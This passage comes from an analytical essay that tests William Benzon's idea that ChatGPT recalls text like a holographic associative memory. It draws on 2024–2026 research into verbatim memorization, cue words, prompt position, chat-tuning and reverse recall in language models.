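The early theory also gives a reason to doubt that ChatGPT could be a hologram in the plain optical sense. For random patterns of similar strength, the signal-to-noise ratio in recall equals the size of the cue divided by the combined size of everything in the store. A six-word cue to a store of a million random words would give a ratio of 6 to 1,000,000. Real text is not random, and frequent repetition would greatly strengthen the soliloquy. Still, Willshaw found that the memories that performed well were all non-linear, with some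 step, such as a threshold, to remove the unwanted patterns. Language models also contain non-linear steps, which makes them less like a photographic plate and more like the devices that he and his colleagues proposed instead.

### Where the comparison with a hologram breaks down

In a holographic memory, any part of a recorded pattern can bring back the rest, and the quality of recall depends on the size of the part. In Benzon's tests, line openings seemed to work better as prompts than fragments from elsewhere. Ambiguous wording, which would trouble any associative memory, could explain some of this difference. But if line openings have an advantage of their own, a holographic model would not explain it. The undergraduates in Rubin's 1977 study, whose recall tended to start and stop at breathing pauses, also seem closer to Benzon's musician than to a holographic plate that works equally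 well from any part. This objection is only moderately strong, because Benzon's evidence for the advantage comes from so few fragments.

ChatGPT's trouble locating fragments is harder to reconcile with the analogy. Benzon explained it by saying that two texts need only make contact for one to evoke the other, whereas locating one inside the other requires a more complex comparison. But holograms are especially good at locating things. He and Hays had described combining a hologram of a printed page with the image of a word, so that every occurrence of the word on the page lights up. The physicist P. J. van Heerden calculated that a hologram of 300 books could instantly recognize and locate a single line. Willshaw and his colleagues replied that finding a fragment in a large text is quite different from reconstructing a pattern from a fragment, which holograms do poorly. ChatGPT showed almost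 the opposite abilities, since it could recite a speech at length but often put the fragment that had prompted it in the wrong part of the speech.

The idea that the program sweeps the whole memory at every step also has problems. Many newer language models use a mixture of experts, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so most of the weights are not used to produce that token. If such a model can recite the soliloquy, as many surely can, recall does not depend on a full sweep.

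Even when a model uses all its weights, that doesn't mean every weight stores part of every text, just as a librarian may walk past all the shelves to fetch one book. Removing some of the weights would be a better test. If the memory is holographic, recall of every text should get a little worse, whichever weights are removed. If the model stores texts more locally, removing the right weights should destroy its recall of one speech and leave the others intact.

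Benzon's view of the model's layers, the successive stages through which it processes each token, also fits poorly with the comparison to a hologram. In a discussion with readers, he said that the early layers seem to handle syntax, and that it makes sense for a model to keep information about single sentences apart from information about larger stretches of text. That is quite plausible, but a holographic plate doesn't separate information in this way.

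### Attention and the text stored in the weights

Benzon could find better support for the associative claim in the mathematics of current models. *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution* (Poggio, 2026) traces a continuous line from the associative memories of the 1960s and 1970s to attention. Attention is the step in which a language model compares the current token with others in the text and draws information from those that match.

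Attention closely resembles the small memory above. It computes how well a cue matches each stored item and returns a mixture of the items weighted by the matches. The main difference is that attention applies an exponential function to the matches, which strongly favors the best one. When the cue (1, 1, 1, 0) matched A by 3 and B by 1, the matrix weighted the two patterns 3 to 1. Exponential weighting would make this about 7.4 to 1. The same formula provably gives one step of a modern Hopfield network, a kind of associative memory that moves from a partial or damaged pattern toward the nearest stored pattern.

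But the items that attention searches come from the current conversation. When Benzon typed "To be or not to be", the other lines of the soliloquy were not in the conversation yet, so attention had no stored copy of them to retrieve, and they had to come from what training had left in the weights. The equivalence therefore explains how a model can find something a user has pasted in, but explains much less about how it recites Hamlet from memory. *Phase-Associative Memory* (Vishwakarma and Agostino, 2026) describes a small language model that adds up associations in a matrix much as W does, and even uses complex numbers, which have a phase as light waves do. However, the matrix accumulates associations from the text that the model is processing, so the design has the same limitation as evidence for Benzon.

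Evidence about the weights themselves is less settled. *How Linearly Associative are Memories in Large Language Models?* examines GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama2-7B, focusing on one weight matrix in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately. A matrix like W keeps its items separate only if their patterns are close to perpendicular, as A and B are. When patterns overlap, recalling one also brings back some of the others. The researchers found that the models' activation patterns were relatively close to perpendicular. This fits a linear associative memory, though a rival account treats the same layers as a set of keys paired with values.

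In *MeMo*, Zanzotto, Ruzzetti and colleagues propose deliberately building associative memory into a language model. The model would store sequences of tokens in layers of explicit associative memories, so that its operators could later make it forget particular texts. Benzon's description would be true of such a model by design, but it remains a hypothesis about what training produced in GPT-3.5.

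### Benzon's later versions, 2025 and 2026

Benzon returned to the idea in January 2025 in a working paper summarizing his research on ChatGPT, *ChatGPT Exploring the Digital Wilderness* (2025). He described language models as associative memories "akin to" those researchers began studying in the 1960s in connection with holography. The abstract, which he edited from summaries by Anthropic's chatbot Claude, mentions behavior "consistent with" mechanisms similar to holographic storage. This wording is more careful than saying that the weights are a holographic memory, and closer to what his tests can support. He acknowledged that the versions of ChatGPT he had tested were no longer available, but he did not think his results depended on their peculiarities.

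In the same month he published *What Miriam Yevick Saw* (2025), a dialogue with Claude about Yevick's larger argument. She held that holographic processing suits geometrically complex objects and step-by-step logical processing suits simple ones. Benzon concluded that intelligence is the ability to assign each part of a problem to the right kind of processing. He wrote of "holographic (neural)" processes as a single category, which makes "holographic" so broad that it covers more or less any neural network, and no test with fragments of a speech could show that a network's memory wasn't holographic. He also conceded that Yevick had worked out her mathematics for visual objects and that, as far as he knew, nobody had extended it to thought in general.

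In *LLMs, the nature of language as a computational object* (April 2026), Benzon makes the main point without referring to holography. An ordinary computer fetches data from a numbered location, whereas an associative memory finds it by its content. He suggests that a language model is a content-addressed memory running on a location-addressed machine. This formulation is Benzon's own, but most of the post consists of long replies from Claude, which goes further and treats the limits of language models as consequences of Yevick's proof.

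He added that such a memory works better with external writing space. People need paper for long calculations, and language models do better when they write out intermediate steps, which he regards as memory outside the model. The experiments by Nwadike and colleagues fit this well, since models were better at finding the previous line when they first wrote out the surrounding ones.

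## What studies of memorized text show, 2024 to 2026

Most researchers who studied memorized text between 2024 and 2026 wanted to know whether language models leak private or copyrighted text, or why models get facts wrong. None of them set out to test Benzon's claims, and none repeated his tests with fragments of *Hamlet* or the Gettysburg Address on a newer model. The closest tests are the one on anthems by Nwadike and colleagues and the one on Shakespeare's sonnets by Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh. But other researchers have measured several things that Benzon made claims about, with much larger samples and sometimes with full control of the training data.

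### Which words work as cues

Benzon thought grammar largely decided which fragments ChatGPT recognized, but later work points more toward distinctive words. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-Neo 125M, a very small base model with public training data. They found 442 memorized passages, for which the model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They then replaced the prompt's tokens one at a time with a random token and checked how much of the continuation the model still reproduced.

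A few distinctive tokens often controlled the whole continuation. In one case, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, cut the correct continuation from 50 tokens to 5. One attention head (one of several units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer) strongly favored rare tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between a token's frequency and the attention it received. Stoehr and colleagues suggested that the model might reduce a passage to a "bag of its rare words" and use that to look up the rest.

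If ChatGPT recognizes a fragment by its words, regardless of their order, that would help explain why a rare word like "bourn" seemed to let it identify the fragment. A fragment with its words scrambled should then work nearly as well as the original, which an explanation based on grammar would not predict. Benzon could have tested this in a few minutes.

GPT-Neo is very different from ChatGPT, though, and the study's examples of memorized passages are boilerplate such as newsletter sign-ups, trademark notices and web page code. Memorized passages were also harder to disrupt, on average, than other passages. In one example, the random token changed only the first words of the continuation before the model returned to the original text. ChatGPT did something similar when it skipped a line of the soliloquy and then continued correctly.

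Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, tested larger models on books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They chose passages that a model could continue word for word, then stopped some of its attention heads from attending to keywords like "dormouse" and "caterpillar". In most of the models this hurt recall more than blocking the same number of random words, but in the two Llama 2 models it made almost no difference. However, of the three ways they compared for choosing keywords, the one that hurt recall most picked words like "be", "had" and "in" for *Alice*. Blocking the words it picked also made the models' writing more repetitive, so some of the damage was probably to their general language ability.

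### The length and position of the prompt

Researchers already knew that longer prompts usually retrieve more memorized text. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues tested this in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), using three chat-tuned models and 50,000 passages of web text. They gave each model the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of a passage and measured the probability it assigned to the next 32. Longer prompts made the original continuation more probable.

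A passage counted as extractable if the natural logarithm of that probability was above −16. That threshold corresponds to an average of about 61 percent per token, or roughly one chance in nine million of producing all 32 tokens on a single try. Many extractable passages would therefore almost never appear in ordinary use.

Satvaty and colleagues also placed another document, related or unrelated, before the prompt. Passages far above the threshold stayed extractable with or without the extra text. Passages near it often changed status, and although more stopped being extractable than became so, some were extractable only with the extra text. The effect was largest for the shortest prompts. Benzon's fragments were far shorter than 32 tokens, so if the trend continues at shorter lengths, the surrounding text should have had a large effect. That fits the apparent effect of his hint about a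 "very well-known speech", though an unrelated document is a very different kind of context from a hint.

Benzon also thought that a text's opening is a better entry point than its interior. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) found a strong, similar effect in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch, mixing excerpts from old books into ordinary web text. Each excerpt was 8,192 tokens long and exactly filled the model's context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. A 50-token prompt from the very start of an excerpt worked well. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt began even 64 tokens further in, and longer prompts only partly made up for it. Longer prompts usually improve recall, but in the smaller models they reduced it when taken from the very start of an excerpt.

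However, "start" here means the start of a training excerpt, not of a line or sentence. Among Benzon's fragments, only "To be or not to be" and "Four score and seven years ago" begin the speeches they come from. The excerpts also appeared in the same position every time during training, whereas people quote the soliloquy at different points in essays, books and web pages. Recall of a famous speech should therefore depend much less on position. The experiment shows that a model can have good and bad entry points, but it doesn't support Benzon's more specific idea that the good ones are at the beginnings of phrases, as they are for a musician.

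### Repetition, popularity and fixed strings

Benzon's claim that repetition turns a text into a fixed string has held up best. Xu and colleagues tested it directly by controlling how often each excerpt appeared in their models' training data, using 500 excerpts at each level of repetition. They gave the models the first 50 tokens of each excerpt and checked whether the models continued it exactly.

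| Times seen in training | Longest perfect continuation, 1-billion-parameter model | Longest perfect continuation, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 50 tokens (2 excerpts) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1 excerpt) | 5,000 tokens (2 excerpts) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1 excerpt) | 8,000 tokens (46 excerpts) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1 excerpt) | 8,000 tokens (131 excerpts) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1 excerpt) | 8,000 tokens (248 excerpts) |

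Benzon had asked what parameters separate his three types. Repetition and model size are clearly two of them. The numbers won't apply to GPT-3.5, since OpenAI trained it on different data, but the soliloquy must have appeared far more than 128 times in any large collection of web text.

Nobody outside the AI companies can count how often a real book appears in the training data, so researchers use its popularity instead. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) studied 81 copyrighted books and found a correlation of 0.704 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and how much of it models could reproduce. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo et al., 2025) found a similar link with the Llama 3 70B models. The researchers reconstructed nearly all of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens, but they could not do this for every book.

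Models' ability to identify a source also seems to depend on how famous it is. In *OWL* (2025), models had to name a book from a passage. They did well on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* but had close to zero accuracy on less prominent books. Benzon tested two of the most famous speeches in English, so his success rates are probably near the top of the range.

Models can also recall texts much longer than a speech. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1, using different settings for each model. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10 percent or less.

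### Recalling a passage from its description

Liu and colleagues provide the best new evidence for associative recall, because their prompts described a passage instead of quoting it. Each prompt named the author and summarized the events of a passage of 300 to 500 words. The standard GPT-4o responded with new prose that followed the plot and never matched the book for more than 26 words in a row. After further training, which did not include the tested books, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 often produced the original wording, in one case for more than 460 words.

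The models often responded to a description of one passage with a different passage from the same book. Among verbatim matches longer than 20 words, 39.9 percent of GPT-4o's came from the wrong passage, compared with 21.1 percent of Gemini's and 14.3 percent of DeepSeek's. When Liu and colleagues ranked each book's passages by similarity to the prompt, the wrongly recalled passages were 4.4 times likelier than chance to be in the most similar tenth. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* came back in response to 23 different descriptions, much as ChatGPT kept answering fragments of the Gettysburg Address with "government of the people".

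A simple chain of wording can't explain this, because a chain needs some of the original wording to start, and the descriptions contained only about a fifth of the passages' content words. Something in the models must connect what a passage is about with how it is worded. The mistakes also look like those of a memory that compares a cue with many stored items and returns a close match. This goes further than Benzon's evidence. His fragments came from the texts they retrieved, and his one prompt that named a topic, the Johnstown flood, produced an account whose wording varied.

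The links may not depend only on meaning. On average, the descriptions included 57 percent of the names in a passage, and two passages about the same characters tend to count as similar. The further training may also have strengthened links that were previously weak or unusable. Still, the results are hard to explain without some kind of associative recall.

Liu and colleagues' findings provide no evidence for holography, because a program that kept a separate copy of each passage, filed under a numerical summary of its content, would make the same sort of mistake. The study examined what the models wrote and did not look at how the weights store the text.

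Stoehr and colleagues ran an experiment close to the test of removing selected weights. They retrained GPT-Neo to stop reciting a memorized passage by changing only the 0.1 percent of its weights most involved in producing that passage. This worked at least as well as changing all the weights and disturbed the model's other continuations less. Changing a random 0.1 percent did not work.

If the text were stored holographically, spread evenly across the weights, the choice of weights should matter much less. But the researchers checked for side effects only on passages the model had not memorized, so the experiment doesn't show whether other memorized texts survived. They also found that the memorized text was spread over many layers, so the model did not keep each passage in a single location either.

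### What a failed answer means

Benzon put all his prompts to a chat-tuned model, and chat-tuning can hide much of the text a model has memorized. Liu and colleagues compared the base and chat-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They measured coverage, the percentage of a book's words that fall within matching runs of at least five words. In the base model, coverage reached 92.0 percent, with up to 2,680 words reproduced in one stretch. In the chat-tuned model, it was between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, depending on the book. Further training on other books raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent, so the chat-tuned model must have retained much of the text it was not producing.

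Coverage is a generous measure because it counts short matches. When the three commercial models in the main experiments were further trained on a different author's work, about three quarters of the covered words were in runs of fewer than ten words. But the difference between the two versions of Llama is far too large for short accidental matches to explain, and it agrees with the gap between base and chat-tuned models on the sonnets. Ma and colleagues found that changing a tiny fraction of a chat-tuned Llama model's weights could restore recall.

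A model can also fail because it starts its answer badly. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked 16 open models factual questions, then gave each model only the first token of the correct answer to the questions it had missed. Depending on the model, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers, excluding answers that were a single token long. A random first token made accuracy worse. The cue gives away some information, so not every corrected answer was a memory that the model already had. However, the models could also reach most of the corrected answers without the cue by reasoning in writing first.

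ChatGPT often began its replies to Benzon's fragments by explaining the phrase. Once it had started that way, it was likely to continue explaining, whether or not it could have named *Hamlet*. Calderon and colleagues also found that writing out intermediate reasoning cut the share of facts the strongest models failed to recall by more than half, to 11 or 12 percent.

These studies make Benzon's failed fragments weak evidence that the model hadn't learned the text. It had surely learned the line containing "native hue of resolution", since ChatGPT recited it in other sessions. The same conclusion doesn't extend to his ghosts, because the books in these studies exist in many copies, while his concert review was on only two websites. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, excerpts that appeared in training fewer than eight times left no verbatim trace longer than 50 tokens. A model could still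 have kept a few facts from the review, but Benzon's guess that such a text mostly dissolves is reasonable.

### The line before

Language models have particular trouble recalling things in reverse. *The Reversal Curse* (2023), which named the problem, found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" did not learn "B is A" and gave the reversed statement no higher probability than a random alternative. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) showed the same problem with song lyrics, which people nearly always write in one order, and proposed training models on reversed text as well.

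Nwadike and colleagues explain why the line before a given line is so hard to produce. Training teaches a model the probability of a line given what came earlier. To find the previous line, the model would have to work backward and choose the line s that makes this product largest:

P(given line | s) × P(s)

The model can calculate both parts for any one candidate, but it would have to try every possible line.

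A model can more easily work backward through a passage if some phrase occurs both before and after it. Nwadike and colleagues trained a small model on sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. Starting from 264, the model could not go directly back to 155, but it could go forward to 79 and from there to 155. They argue that titles serve as the repeated phrase in real texts. For instance, "Star-Spangled Banner" appears 73 times in the Wikipedia article on the US anthem.

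This is a plausible explanation for one of Benzon's more puzzling results, in which ChatGPT responded to "The insolence of office" with the soliloquy from its beginning. People who quote the phrase often name the speech, and the name often comes just before the speech's opening words. A model could therefore get from the middle to the beginning while only moving forward. The same route could explain some of the mistakes in locating fragments. In the small model, continuations that had followed the repeated number equally often came up equally often. With real texts, the name of a speech would mostly lead to its most quoted passages, which for the Gettysburg Address are the opening and the ending. Nobody has checked whether GPT-3.5 worked this way.

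Newer models still have some trouble with the direction of a question. Calderon and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, list question direction and the obscurity of a fact as the two things that make stored facts harder to recall.

### The order of passages

A test of order offers a rough parallel to Benzon's distinction between identifying and locating. *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell which of two passages from the same book, each 20 or 50 words long, came first. Guessing gives 50 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a close relative of the model Benzon used, scored 52 percent from memory and 86 percent when the prompt also contained the relevant part of the book. These results fit what Nwadike and colleagues found with the anthem.

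Pink and colleagues deliberately chose nine books that the models were unlikely to have seen, which makes the low score from memory less surprising. They then trained two small chat-tuned models on the books, but the models' scores did not improve. This result is more informative, but a little training on a new book is far less exposure than seeing the soliloquy thousands of times, and the study doesn't report whether the two models could recite any of the text.

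Pink and colleagues also tested 155 people who had recently read Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. They were right 64 percent of the time with 50-word passages and 56 percent with 20-word ones. They did reliably better than guessing only when the passages were more than 4,000 words apart, many times the length of either speech Benzon used. People who know a speech by heart would surely do better, but a fair comparison with ChatGPT would require giving both the same pairs of lines from *Hamlet*.
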